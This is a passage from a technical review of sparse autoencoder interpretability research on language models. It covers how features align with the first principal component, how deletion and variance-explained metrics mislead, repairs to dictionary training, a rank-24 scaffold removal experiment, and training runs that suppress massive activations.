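In GPT-2, the top features recur much less often than features chosen at random. One would expect the opposite, since the features that matter most to the model should be the easiest for training to find again. Seven of the ten models show this pattern, but the two Gemma models, in which PC1 is least dominant, do not.

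The unmatched features at the top are mostly partial copies of PC1. Delisle and Tan measure a feature's alignment by its squared cosine with PC1. Features with an alignment below about 0.01 recur at the normal rate for the dictionary. The next group, which they call tiles, has higher alignment and contains 38 to 106 features per model, about 1% of those in use. At most 2.6% of tiles recur. Features with an alignment of 0.6 or more recur in every run, but five of the ten dictionaries contain none.

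In GPT-2, about 1.4% of tokens have extremely long vectors. At those tokens, 63 of the dictionary's 64 active features have an alignment of at least 0.01 with PC1, compared with about 3 at ordinary tokens. The parts of these features that lie outside PC1 largely cancel. To measure this, Delisle and Tan divided the total of the parts' squared lengths by the squared length of their vector sum. The ratio is close to 1 for random sets of features, 1.9 for the PC1-aligned features of Gemma-2-9B and 457 for those of Qwen-2.5-7B.

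The tiles within a dictionary don't seem to be freely exchangeable. In eight models, Delisle and Tan kept the rest of the dictionary fixed and retrained only the PC1-aligned features from 40 random starting points. None of the new sets came within 1% of the original set's reconstruction error. The other features in a dictionary may adapt to its particular tiles, so whole dictionaries seem easier to exchange than the tiles within one.

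The ranking also depends on which predictions count toward the loss. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with ten runs, leaving out the prediction at the first position raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 5.5% to 70%, without retraining. The tiles in GPT-2 therefore seem to rank high largely because of that one prediction per text.

### What deleting a feature measures

A feature with value $z$ and direction $d$ contributes $q = z\,d$. If $P$ projects onto PC1, the part of $q$ along PC1 is $Pq$ and the part outside it is $(I-P)q$. Delisle and Tan deleted each part separately for the 50 most important features. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, deleting only the part outside PC1 did 88% to 100% as much damage as deleting the whole feature. Across nine models the range was 71% to 107%. The damage from deleting a single feature therefore mostly does not measure how much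 the model needs PC1.

Deleting the features together changes the picture. For the top 50 features in Qwen-2.5-7B, the damage in nats was:

| | Whole features | Only the parts along PC1 | Only the parts outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted one at a time, damage added up | 5.504 | 0.276 | 5.072 |
| Deleted together | 5.652 | 4.433 | 1.982 |

Deleting one feature's part along PC1 removes only a small fraction of a very large value, and attention sinks don't depend on its exact size, but deleting all 50 features' parts along PC1 removes enough to affect them. Deleting the parts outside PC1 together does less harm than one would expect from deleting each separately, because many of those parts cancel each other out.

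Delisle and Tan also deleted a broader group in each model, consisting of all features whose alignment with PC1 was more than five times the median. Their results can be set beside the direct edit from their other experiment, which replaced the PC1 coefficient with its overall mean. All figures are increases in loss, in nats:

| Model | Features | PC1 at overall mean | Features' parts along PC1 deleted | Features' other parts deleted | Whole features deleted |
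|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 455 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 1.318 | 2.385 |
| Pythia-160M | 486 | 0.223 | 0.224 | 1.044 | 1.202 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 713 | 0.545 | 0.572 | 0.437 | 1.041 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 114 | 0.411 | 0.421 | 0.120 | 0.588 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 935 | 2.010 | 2.148 | 0.558 | 2.626 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 141 | 5.865 | 6.114 | 0.662 | 7.719 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 585 | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.780 | 0.977 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 352 | 0.330 | 0.348 | 0.831 | 1.193 |

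In every model, the damage from deleting the features' components along PC1 is within 7% of the damage from editing PC1 directly. This is expected because these dictionaries reconstruct an activation's deviation from the average, so deleting everything they contribute along PC1 returns the PC1 coefficient to its average. The result has the same limits as the direct edit. For instance, in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, using each position's mean instead of the overall mean removed almost all the damage.

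In all eight models, deleting the whole features does more harm than editing PC1. In Gemma-2-2B it does about five times as much, so using the harm from deletion to measure how much the model depends on PC1 would overstate that dependence about fivefold.

### How variance explained hides errors

The usual quality score for a sparse autoencoder is the fraction of variance that it leaves unexplained:

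$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mu\|^2}$$

PC1 is perpendicular to everything else, so the squared error splits into two parts. Let $w$ be PC1's share of the variance, and write $\mathrm{FVU}_1$ and $\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{rest}}$ for the same fraction computed only along PC1 and only outside it. Then

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_1 + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{rest}}$$

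Sparse autoencoders rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, since errors there would dominate the training loss. Setting $\mathrm{FVU}_1$ to zero gives

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{rest}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1-w}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 0.99888, so the factor $1/(1-w)$ is about 890. The dictionaries leave 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, and multiplying this by the factor gives the earlier figure of 33% unexplained outside PC1. A dictionary containing only PC1 would already explain 99.89% of the total variance, so a score of 99.96% is much less impressive than it sounds. The factor is about 32 in GPT-2 and 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B. Measured ratios agree with the formula to within 0.2%.

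The dictionaries do learn a good deal outside PC1. Rebuilding Qwen's activations from PC1 and the next 64 principal components leaves 59% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, about twice as much as the dictionary leaves.

Even the corrected score is a poor guide to what the model needs. Replacing Qwen's activations with their reconstructions raises the loss by 0.12 nats. In Pythia-6.9B, the same replacement raises it by 0.24 nats, although the dictionary leaves slightly less variance unexplained outside PC1 (28%). *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung et al., 2026) reports a similar mismatch for dictionaries trained only on the part of each layer's activations that an earlier layer doesn't predict. In Pythia-1.4B, these dictionaries explained 78% to 86% of the variance, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary ones. But they preserved the model's loss better at every level of sparsity when used to rebuild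 four layers from clean activations.

The problem also depends on which tokens a dictionary is trained on. Qwen Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Qwen models, was trained without tokens that have extremely long vectors. At the early and middle layers that Delisle and Tan tested, its unexplained fraction outside PC1 was 92 to 220 times its total unexplained fraction. When they removed the 0.8% of tokens with extremely long vectors from the test, the ratio was about 1.03. Delisle and Tan also trained GPT-2 dictionaries without such tokens. When they used these dictionaries on all tokens, the model's loss was 5.32 nats, compared with 4.11 for ordinary dictionaries. Leaving these tokens out of training improves a dictionary's score on ordinary tokens but makes it unable to handle the excluded ones.

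### Three repairs

One fix is an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the active values to the training loss. In the two-feature example that sum is 5,000, compared with 3,000 for a single aligned feature, so the penalty favors alignment. In GPT-2 the penalty raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Dictionaries trained with a standard L1 objective instead of TopK reached 95% to 100% in all eight models the researchers tested.

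In GPT-2, however, the penalty didn't work quite as the example suggests. The number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to about 1,300 instead of shrinking to one, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. But 72% of them now recurred, so the penalty evidently made training produce the same decomposition each time, though not a simple one. The penalty's strength also needs care, because in other GPT-2 runs with different training settings, the same penalty left almost no features active.

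Initializing one feature along PC1 is a gentler way to encourage alignment. In GPT-2, this reduced the median number of tiles from 65 to one and raised the share of matches from 5.5% to 68%, but it increased the unexplained fraction outside PC1 from 14.9% to 16.5%. Doubling the dictionary size left 64 tiles.

The bypass takes PC1 out of the dictionary's job. With $P$ projecting onto PC1, the dictionary sees only the remainder, and the PC1 component goes straight to the output:

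$$\hat h = \mu + P(h-\mu) + \mathrm{SAE}\big((I-P)(h-\mu)\big)$$

In the models with an inversion, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 then had a match. The unexplained fraction outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% in the other models. In Qwen, the degradation from using reconstructions fell from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. The bypass uses one extra number per token, but this explains little of the gain in Qwen, because a version with the same total budget kept 99% of the gain.

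These results support one part of Deng and colleagues' thesis, that sparse features are a wasteful way to store a dominant direction. They don't show that the direction carries meaning, since the bypass only copies it. They also concern a single direction, not a scaffold of many. In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 before training raised the share of matches from 4% to 86%. Removing 2 to 50 components gave shares between 74% and 90%, no clear improvement over removing PC1 alone.

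The simplest repair for an existing dictionary is to rank only the features with an alignment below 0.01. This excludes at most 4% of features, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 recur. In GPT-2, the average damage for the new top 50 is 0.013 nats, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50.

The new rankings, which leave out the aligned features, are also more useful for controlling some models. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five features from the top 50 of each ranking. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, this never worked with the original ranking, but worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively, with the new one. In Gemma-2-2B, it worked about 65% of the time with either ranking.

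### Dense latents and opposed pairs

The tiles in GPT-2 are active mainly at the few tokens with very long vectors, whereas a dense latent is active on more than 10% of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that dense latents in Gemma 2 2B tend to form pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions. Since a latent's value can't be negative, a dictionary needs two latents to represent a direction along which activations vary both ways. If the coefficient along that direction is 5 at one token and −3 at another, one latent takes the value 5 at the first token and its opposite takes the value 3 at the second.

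To measure this, they compared each latent with every other latent, both in the direction that the encoder reads and in the direction that the decoder writes:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos\!\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(i)}, W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(j)}\big)\,\cos\!\big(W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(i)}, W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(j)}\big)$$

Two exactly opposed latents score 1, because both cosines are −1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and with TopK dictionaries.

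One such pair reconstructs most of PC1, with a cosine above 0.75. This fits Delisle and Tan's finding that their Gemma-2-2B dictionaries contained two highly aligned features. However, the other dense latents have little of their length in even the top five principal components. The dense part of the activations is therefore mostly distinct from the top principal components in this model.

Many dense latents carry information about the text. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, some respond to nouns and verbs, and others make next tokens that begin with a certain letter more likely. One pair in the last layer is closely related to the uncertainty of the model's prediction. Removing the pair's direction makes the prediction more certain, but much less so when normalization is frozen, so the direction works partly by rescaling the rest of the vector. These latents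 are better candidates for a "semantically informative" scaffold than PC1, although Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents.

In their retraining experiment, few dense latents formed after they removed the subspace spanned by the existing ones. They used layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and got the same result with two dictionary sizes. The experiment counted dense latents but didn't measure the model's loss, so it doesn't show that the model needs the subspace. It also doesn't show that each latent corresponds to a direction the model uses. As the researchers point out, dense latents may together span the right subspace while each one mixes several of the model's own directions, which is the two-feature problem in more dimensions.

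### Stable features in small Pythia models

A May 2026 study by Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, *Features have life history. And we should care*, seems to contradict the finding that important features don't recur. They trained separate dictionaries at seven points during the training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, using four layers of each model, and matched features between checkpoints by correlating their activations over 20,000 tokens. They called a feature a persistent carrier if it was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start, and found 51 carriers in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one.

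They then removed all the carriers at once, across all four layers. The controls were features that respond to similarly broad contexts but didn't persist, and narrower features matched for how often they are active. These are the increases in loss in nats, with 95% intervals where the paper gives them clearly for every group:

| Model | Carriers | Broad features that didn't persist | Narrow features |
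|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) |
| Pythia-410M | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The carriers matter more than either control in Pythia-410M. In Pythia-160M, their interval overlaps that of the broad features, so the evidence that persistence itself matters is weaker there. The paper describes the edit as zeroing in one place and as replacement with the average in another, so it is unclear which kind of dependence the numbers measure.

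In Pythia-160M, nearly all the increase in loss from removing carriers comes from those that are hardest to interpret. Removing 19 of these, which respond to features such as replacement characters for unreadable bytes, fragments of Chinese text and separators, raised the loss by 0.91 nats, with a very wide interval of 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the 32 carriers with clearer meanings raised it by 0.001 nats. Most of these readable carriers therefore seem to have little effect on the loss, although Stecher and colleagues call the whole group a "carrier scaffold".

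Both findings can be true because the studies define a stable feature differently. Stecher and colleagues match features by when they are active, while Delisle and Tan match them by direction. In the two-feature example, $0.6\,v + 0.8\,u$ and $0.6\,v + 0.8\,u'$ are active at the same tokens with the same values, so they would match perfectly by activation but not by direction. When Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis from other random starting points, the number of carriers changed by at most 12%, but the carriers could still have different directions.

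It is less clear whether the carriers are tiles. They are hard to interpret and important as a group, which would fit. But deleting carriers one at a time did not distinguish them from other features, whereas deleting a single tile does conspicuous damage in Delisle and Tan's experiments. The controls also don't match the carriers' activation sizes or their alignment with PC1. It would help to measure that alignment, and then to delete separately the part of the carriers that lies along PC1 and the part that lies outside it.

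### Comparing features with a subspace fairly

Deleting a feature differs from projecting out its direction. In the two-feature example, deleting $d_1$ turns $3000\,v$ into $1500\,v - 2000\,u$. Projecting out $d_1$ gives $1920\,v - 1440\,u$, because it removes everything along $d_1$, including part of what $d_2$ contributes. It should therefore be clear which edit a comparison uses.

Both edits should start from the same activation. If one starts from the dictionary's reconstruction and the other from the original, the reconstruction error enters only one of them. It is cleaner to subtract the chosen features from the original activation and leave the error in place:

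$$h' = h - \sum_{j \in J} z_j d_j \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad h' = h - P(h-\mu)$$

Here $J$ is the set of deleted features and $P$ projects onto the tested subspace. Mean replacement is usually the right counterpart to deleting features, because turning off every feature in a dictionary trained on deviations from the average leaves roughly the average activation.

The number of features removed is a poor measure of the size of the edit. In GPT-2, the 455 features aligned with PC1 span 455 of the stream's 768 dimensions, although the aim is to remove only one. Reports should give the number of dimensions the features span, how much variance their removal takes out, and how far it moves each token's vector. Deng and colleagues' removal of 787 features needs the same check. Random control features should match the tested ones in activation size, at the same tokens if possible.

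Researchers should delete the features both together and one at a time, and should test the parts of the features inside and outside the subspace separately. If most of the damage comes from the parts outside, the experiment has measured the effect of breaking the cancellation between features, not whether the model needs the subspace. Tokens with massive activations should be included in both tests or in neither, since a few of them can determine the result.

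The result should also hold for more than one dictionary. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues deleted features that respond to a single word and measured how much the model's score for that word fell. They compared two kinds of dictionary on Gemma-3-1B. In the last quarter of the layers, the average fall was 0.229 with one kind and 0.043 with the other. Deletion did significantly more harm than controls of similar activation size in 18 of 25 layers with the first kind, but in only 9 of 26 with the second. The dictionaries were trained differently in several ways, and Cho and colleagues could not identify which difference was responsible. A subspace found by PCA doesn't depend on how a dictionary was trained, so a fair test compares the subspace's effect with the range of effects across several dictionaries, including some trained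 with a bypass or an L1 penalty.

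## The rank-24 scaffold experiment and how far its numbers go

Deng and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that compare a dense subspace with sparse features in the same model. When they removed a learned 24-dimensional component from Gemma-2-2B, its loss rose to 7.5 times the normal value. On ordinary text, a loss that high is worse than random guessing, so lost information can't explain all of the damage. PCA found nearly the same subspace, but removing that version did far less harm, for which there are several possible reasons.

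### A dense path beside the sparse one

An ordinary sparse autoencoder has to rebuild the whole activation from sparse features. Deng and colleagues gave it help in the form of a linear bottleneck of rank 24, which runs alongside it:

$$\hat h = B A h + \mathrm{SAE}(\cdot)$$

The matrix $A$ compresses the activation into 24 numbers, $B$ turns them back into a vector, and the sparse features reconstruct the rest. The 24 numbers can be positive or negative and can be active at every token, so anything dense can pass through them without using up the sparsity budget. Delisle and Tan's bypass works similarly, but it uses one direction fixed in advance by PCA. The scaffold learns all 24 of its directions during training, and they make up about 1% of the 2,304 dimensions at layer 12.

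Deng and colleagues tried this with BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. BatchTopK limits the number of active features per batch instead of per token, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones must work without the larger ones. The bottleneck reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. This agrees with the earlier retraining experiment by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, in which few dense latents formed after their subspace was removed. Together, these results are good evidence that dense latents come from dense structure in the activations.

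It is less clear whether this structure is the same as the top principal components, which is what Deng and colleagues report. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that most dense latents have little of their length in the top five components. Both findings can hold if the dense latents lie mainly among components 6 to 24. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also found that the dense subspace stays fairly stable from layer 10 to layer 22 but differs in the first and last layers. A result at layer 12 may therefore apply to much of the middle of the model, but probably not to its ends.

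The bottleneck also improved two quality scores at the same sparsity. Sparse probing measures how well a handful of features can classify texts. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting the features tied to one class harms the classifier for that class without harming the others. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tracked the second score while four autoencoders trained. The score rose with training when the test deleted up to 10 features and fell when it deleted 50 or more, so a gain is more convincing if it appears at several numbers of deleted features.

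### The removals

These are the results of the removal experiments:

| Removed | Loss relative to the unedited model | MMLU topic classification |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 98.7% |
| The bottleneck's component | 7.5 | Chance |
| Top 24 principal components | 2.8 | – |
| 787 sparse features most aligned with the component | 2.9 | – |
| 2,048 sparse features aligned with topics | – | Almost unchanged |

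MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. The abstract gives the losses only as ratios. It does not state the baseline, the evaluation text, how the edits treated averages and the start marker, the similarity measure behind calling the learned and PCA subspaces "near-identical", or whether the topic classifier was retrained after each removal. "Raising next-token cross-entropy by 7.5×" usually means raising it to 7.5 times the baseline, but it could mean 8.5 times.

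### Worse than guessing

Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so uniform guessing costs

$$\ln 256{,}000 \approx 12.45 \text{ nats}$$

Dividing by 7.5 gives 1.66. If the unedited model's loss was above 1.66 nats, the edited model did worse than uniform guessing. Published figures for Gemma-2-2B are higher than that. The perplexity of 8.05 that Owen and colleagues measured with long contexts corresponds to 2.09 nats, and Delisle and Tan measured between 3.00 and 3.11 nats on short Wikipedia paragraphs. Applied to these baselines, the reported ratios give the following losses in nats:

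| Unedited | Without the bottleneck's component | Without the top 24 principal components | Without the 787 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.09 | 15.7 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| 3.00 | 22.5 | 8.4 | 8.7 |

Like Mistral 7B after zeroing, the edited model must be confidently wrong. Suppose that it puts nearly all its probability on one wrong token and spreads a small remainder $\varepsilon$ evenly over the others. Its loss is then about

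$$L = \ln 256{,}000 + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

A loss of 15.7 nats corresponds to putting 96% of the probability on a wrong token every time, and 22.5 nats corresponds to 99.996%. Later blocks evidently receive vectors they can't process sensibly.

The loss from uniform guessing, 12.45 nats, is a generous upper limit on the loss that missing information alone could explain, because a model that knew only how common each token is would do better. Some of the damage from the other two removals may therefore also be malfunction, especially if the baseline was near 3 nats.

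A simple check separates overconfidence from the rest. One divides all the edited model's output scores by a constant $T$ and looks for the value that gives the lowest loss:

$$L_{\min} = \min_{T > 0} L(z/T) \le \ln 256{,}000$$

A very large $T$ makes the probabilities uniform, so the minimum can't exceed the loss of uniform guessing. The gap between $L$ and $L_{\min}$ is the part of the loss that comes from overconfidence. The remaining loss, $L_{\min}$, may still come partly from malfunction, since a broken model can also rank the tokens badly.

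### Ratios, differences and recovered loss

A ratio of losses is hard to interpret without the baseline loss. A difference in nats can be interpreted directly. If the loss rises by $\Delta L$, the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta L}$. With a baseline of 2.09 nats, a ratio of 2.8 means a rise of 3.8 nats, which divides that probability by 43. With a baseline of 3.00 nats, the same ratio means a rise of 5.4 nats, which divides it by about 220. Longer contexts usually lower the baseline, so text length alone could change the ratio.

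The ratios also understate the contrast between the removals. Removing the learned component raised the ratio from 1 to 7.5, an increase of 6.5, while removing the principal components raised it from 1 to 2.8, an increase of 1.8. The first removal therefore did 3.6 times as much damage as the second, whereas dividing 7.5 by 2.8 gives only 2.7. The factor of 3.6 doesn't depend on the baseline, provided that all the runs used the same text.

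Another option is to normalize by the damage from a complete ablation. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a blog post on evaluating sparse autoencoders, recommends a measure of this kind alongside the plain loss. In its usual form, the share of the loss recovered is

$$R = \frac{L_{\mathrm{ablated}} - L_{\mathrm{edited}}}{L_{\mathrm{ablated}} - L_{\mathrm{unedited}}}$$

The recovered share works poorly when the ablated model is worse than guessing, because the inflated denominator makes every other edit look mild. If scaffold removal is the reference, removing the top 24 principal components would have a recovered share of $(7.5 - 2.8)/6.5$, or 72%, even though it nearly triples the model's loss.

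For comparing removals, the losses themselves are the most useful figures, because readers can work out both differences and ratios from them. Next-token accuracy is a good complement, since it can't fall below zero and doesn't punish overconfidence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unedited and edited predictions adds something else:

$$D = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{P'(x)}$$

Here $P$ and $P'$ are the probabilities before and after the edit. This measures how far the predictions moved, even where the loss on the actual next token stayed the same or improved.

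### Why nearly the same subspace could do so much more harm

Projecting out the learned subspace can't remove more variance than projecting out the top 24 principal components, if both use the same tokens. Something other than the amount of variance removed must account for the extra damage. The explanations below are hypotheses, and the published ratios fit several of them.

**A small angle.** Suppose a token has a coefficient of 3,000 along a direction $v$, and one projects out a direction that is 5° away from $v$. What is left has a length of

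$$3000 \sin 5^\circ \approx 261$$

Only about 23 of this leftover lies along $v$. The other 260 is perpendicular to $v$, in a direction where the token may have had no component before. If the rest of the vector has length 45, as in the earlier toy sequence, the leftover also dominates the next normalization, making the rest of the vector about six times smaller than it would be after an exact removal.

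The coefficient in Gemma-2-2B is probably less extreme. In Delisle and Tan's data, which had about 79 tokens per sequence, PC1 accounted for 76.5% of the variance. If the start marker alone produced that variance, its coefficient would be about 16 times the typical size of an ordinary token's variation outside PC1. A 5° error in the direction would leave a remainder 1.4 times that size, which is still enough to matter.

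Two subspaces can have a high overall similarity score and still differ by a large angle in one direction. If two 24-dimensional subspaces have an average squared cosine of 0.99, they could share 23 directions exactly and differ by 29° in the last one. If the large values lie along that last direction, nearly half of a coefficient of 3,000 would remain as an error. We can't tell from the angle which removal should do more harm, because either subspace could be the one that misses the large direction. We could find out by measuring the length of what each edit leaves at the start marker.

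The bottleneck's map $BA$ need not be an orthogonal projection, so subtracting its output from an activation may not remove exactly what lies in its subspace. Training only requires the outputs of the bottleneck and the sparse features to add up to the original activation. For example, if the activation is 3,000 along $v$, the bottleneck could contribute 3,600 and the sparse features −600. The reconstruction would be perfect, but subtracting the bottleneck's output from the activation would leave −600, a large value with the wrong sign.

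The map also involves two subspaces: the one that $A$ reads from and the one that $B$ writes to. They can differ, and a comparison with PCA may cover only one of them. Deng and colleagues may have turned the learned directions into a proper projection before removing them, in which case this explanation fails. Otherwise, one can test it by building an orthonormal basis $Q$ for the columns of $B$ and comparing

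$$h' = h - BAh \qquad \text{with} \qquad h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

If the second edit raised the loss only about as much as removing the principal components did, the gap would be due to the form of the edit rather than the choice of directions.

Removing principal components often leaves the average in place, whereas subtracting the bottleneck's output removes everything it writes, including any constant part. The scaffold figure might therefore measure how much the model depends on the scaffold being present, while the principal-component figure measures how much it depends on variation along those components.

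This could easily produce a gap of the right order of magnitude. When Owen and colleagues tested the same model, zeroing the massive activations multiplied the loss by 2.2, while replacing them with their averages did no harm. The bottleneck might also hold a nearly constant direction that PCA ignores, unless the autoencoder's bias already supplies it. Two subspaces that share 23 of 24 directions have an average squared cosine of at least 0.96, so they could well count as near-identical.

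Many researchers leave out the start marker when they train a dictionary. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes doing so at the same layer of the same model. If Deng and colleagues trained the bottleneck this way but edited every token during the test, they applied $BA$ to a vector unlike any it was trained on, so its output for that vector could be almost anything.

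Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries without extremely long vectors, and these dictionaries performed badly when tested on all tokens in Gemma-2-2B. Their squared error was 6.4 times the total variance of the activations, and the model's loss was 3.77 nats, compared with 3.04 for ordinary dictionaries.

The scaffold also depends on whether the data used to fit it includes the start marker. Delisle and Tan's scores for public dictionaries at layer 12, measured without special tokens, imply that PC1 holds about 20% of the variance there. A scaffold fitted to such data would be much less dominated by a single direction than one fitted with the marker.

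The most informative further run would leave the start marker unedited in all conditions. If removing the component still multiplied the loss by several times, the model would depend on dense structure at ordinary tokens, which is more interesting than showing again that it needs its massive activations. If most of the increase in loss disappeared, the 7.5-fold rise would be little evidence of how the model uses the meaning of the text.

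### Topics that can be read and topics that are used

The main evidence that the scaffold carries meaning is that removing it lowered topic classification accuracy from 98.7% to chance. Chance would be about 2% for 57 equally common subjects and 25% for four broad areas. But accuracy at chance can mean either that the topic information is gone or that the classifier can no longer use it.

Removing a large component without keeping its average can shift all of a classifier's scores by the same amount. For example, a classifier might separate two topics by the sign of a score, with texts on one topic at +1 and texts on the other at −1. If an edit lowers every score by 5, the texts end up at −4 and −6, and the classifier assigns them all to the same topic. Its accuracy falls to 50%, though the topics are as far apart as before and a classifier trained on the edited activations would separate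 them perfectly.

A retrained classifier probably wouldn't fail too, because a text's topic affects many of its words and should leave traces in the other 2,280 dimensions. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on sentiment, emotion and news topics, using activations from Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy was 86.0% both with the full activations and without PC1. It was 39.7% with PC1 alone and 48% with 20 randomly chosen sparse features, compared with roughly 35% for guessing. This kind of information seems to be widely spread, and PC1 adds almost nothing to it. If the scaffold does hold most of the topic information, the other 23 directions must carry it.

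Some dense latents at layer 12 are good candidates. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues describe pairs of opposed latents that are active at different times as a text changes subject. One pair seemed to distinguish facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When they pushed the activations toward one latent of a pair, the model's continuation often moved toward the corresponding subject. A language model then judged which of the two subjects each continuation matched. For the pair above, 4% of the judgments were unclear when the judge saw examples from the same text, compared with 71% when it saw examples from other texts.

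Changing the dense direction changed what the model wrote, which is evidence that the model uses it to keep track of its subject. But the direction's meaning seems to depend on the text, so it would help an MMLU classifier little, since the classifier needs each subject to look similar across texts. The topic information that the classifier uses may well lie in other directions.

A classifier's accuracy can't show that the model uses the topic information, because the classifier may read information from the activations that the model ignores. The rise in loss doesn't show it either, because an edit that leaves the model worse than guessing would disrupt its use of every kind of information. A better test would be to swap the scaffold component between texts on different subjects, at matching positions. The large values would stay close to normal, and if the model used the topic information,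 its predictions should shift toward the other text's vocabulary.

### What redundancy in the dictionary shows

Deleting 787 aligned features causes a 2.9-fold rise, compared with 7.5-fold for removing the bottleneck's subspace and 2.8-fold for removing the top 24 principal components. Deng and colleagues consider the effect of deleting the features mild, and interpret it as a sign that the dictionary stores the scaffold redundantly. The effect is mild relative to the bottleneck, but measured against PCA, the features account for all the damage. The claim that feature deletion misses most of the component therefore depends on the unexplained gap between the two subspace removals.

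The two edits could also do equal damage by removing different things. The 787 features could span up to a third of the stream's dimensions, and deleting features that normally cancel each other can do damage outside the subspace of interest. But few of the features may be active at a given token. In a dictionary of 16,384 features with 64 active at a time, 787 features of average frequency would supply only about three of the 64. Features aligned with a dense component are probably active more often than average, but counting how many of the 787 are active at each token would show how large the edit was.

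Part of the scaffold may not be in any feature. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) studied the error in autoencoders' reconstructions of activations. Replacing the original activations with reconstructions raises the model's loss, and they found that even the part of the error that a linear map can't predict from the activation contributes a proportional share of that rise. If Deng and colleagues subtracted features from the original activation and left the error in place, any part of the scaffold in the error survived. If they used reconstructions instead, that part was missing before they deleted any features.

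The result for the 2,048 topic features is ambiguous. Topic classification may survive their deletion because other features repeat the information, because the reconstruction error carries it, or because the classifier never relied on the deleted features. *The Gradient Does Not See Rank* (2026) reports a similarly ambiguous result from a fine-tuned GPT-2, where reducing the rank of a matrix built from the model's activations changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The task may not depend on rank, or the edited positions may never have held the relevant information, and the edit alone can't show which.

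Training a classifier on the 2,048 features alone would help narrow this down. High accuracy would show that they contain topic information, and the unchanged result after deleting them would then be good evidence that the information also exists elsewhere. Deleting more features until accuracy falls would show how widely the information is spread.

Redundancy would still be a property of one dictionary. The bottleneck's 24 numbers may well describe the component more compactly than hundreds of sparse features do, and the fall in dense latents supports that, but it doesn't follow that no sparse description could suit the component. The training penalty affects which features rebuild a large direction, and Cho and colleagues found that the damage from deleting features also depends on the dictionary. Repeating the 787-feature test with several dictionaries would show how much of the redundancy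 comes from the activations and how much from how each dictionary represents them.

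## Whether a model could be trained without them

Even a perfect removal experiment on Gemma-2-2B would not show whether someone could have trained an equally good model without the large directions. Answering that requires new training runs. Several groups have now trained language models with far smaller activations and no measurable loss in performance, so a good model does not need massive activations. It is less certain whether a model can do without the rescaling that outlier dimensions provide.

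### What a training run has to match

The test is to change one part of the architecture or the optimizer, train again on the same data, and compare the final loss with that of an unchanged model. If the losses match, the next step is to check for the large values in the new model. They may be gone, they may have moved to another token, another dimension or the weights, or a different mechanism may produce them in the same form.

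Matching the loss matters because a model can have smaller activations simply by being worse. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues cut the size of each attention head from 128 dimensions to 8, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 291, but perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.3. Each version also needs its own learning rate, since a change to the model can make training unstable at a rate that works for the original.

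One good model without large values is enough to refute the claim that every good model needs them. A failed attempt to train such a model is much weaker evidence that they are needed, because another design might have worked.

Most of the runs below were evaluated by the largest single value or the kurtosis instead of variance shares, so they provide more evidence about massive activations and outlier dimensions than about the 24-dimensional scaffold of Deng and colleagues.

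### Suppressing massive activations and sinks separately

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, changing one component at a time. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave, on average, more than 30% of its attention to some position in the first half of a 64-token text.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
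| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalizing only queries and keys at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Input-dependent gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One input-dependent gate per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
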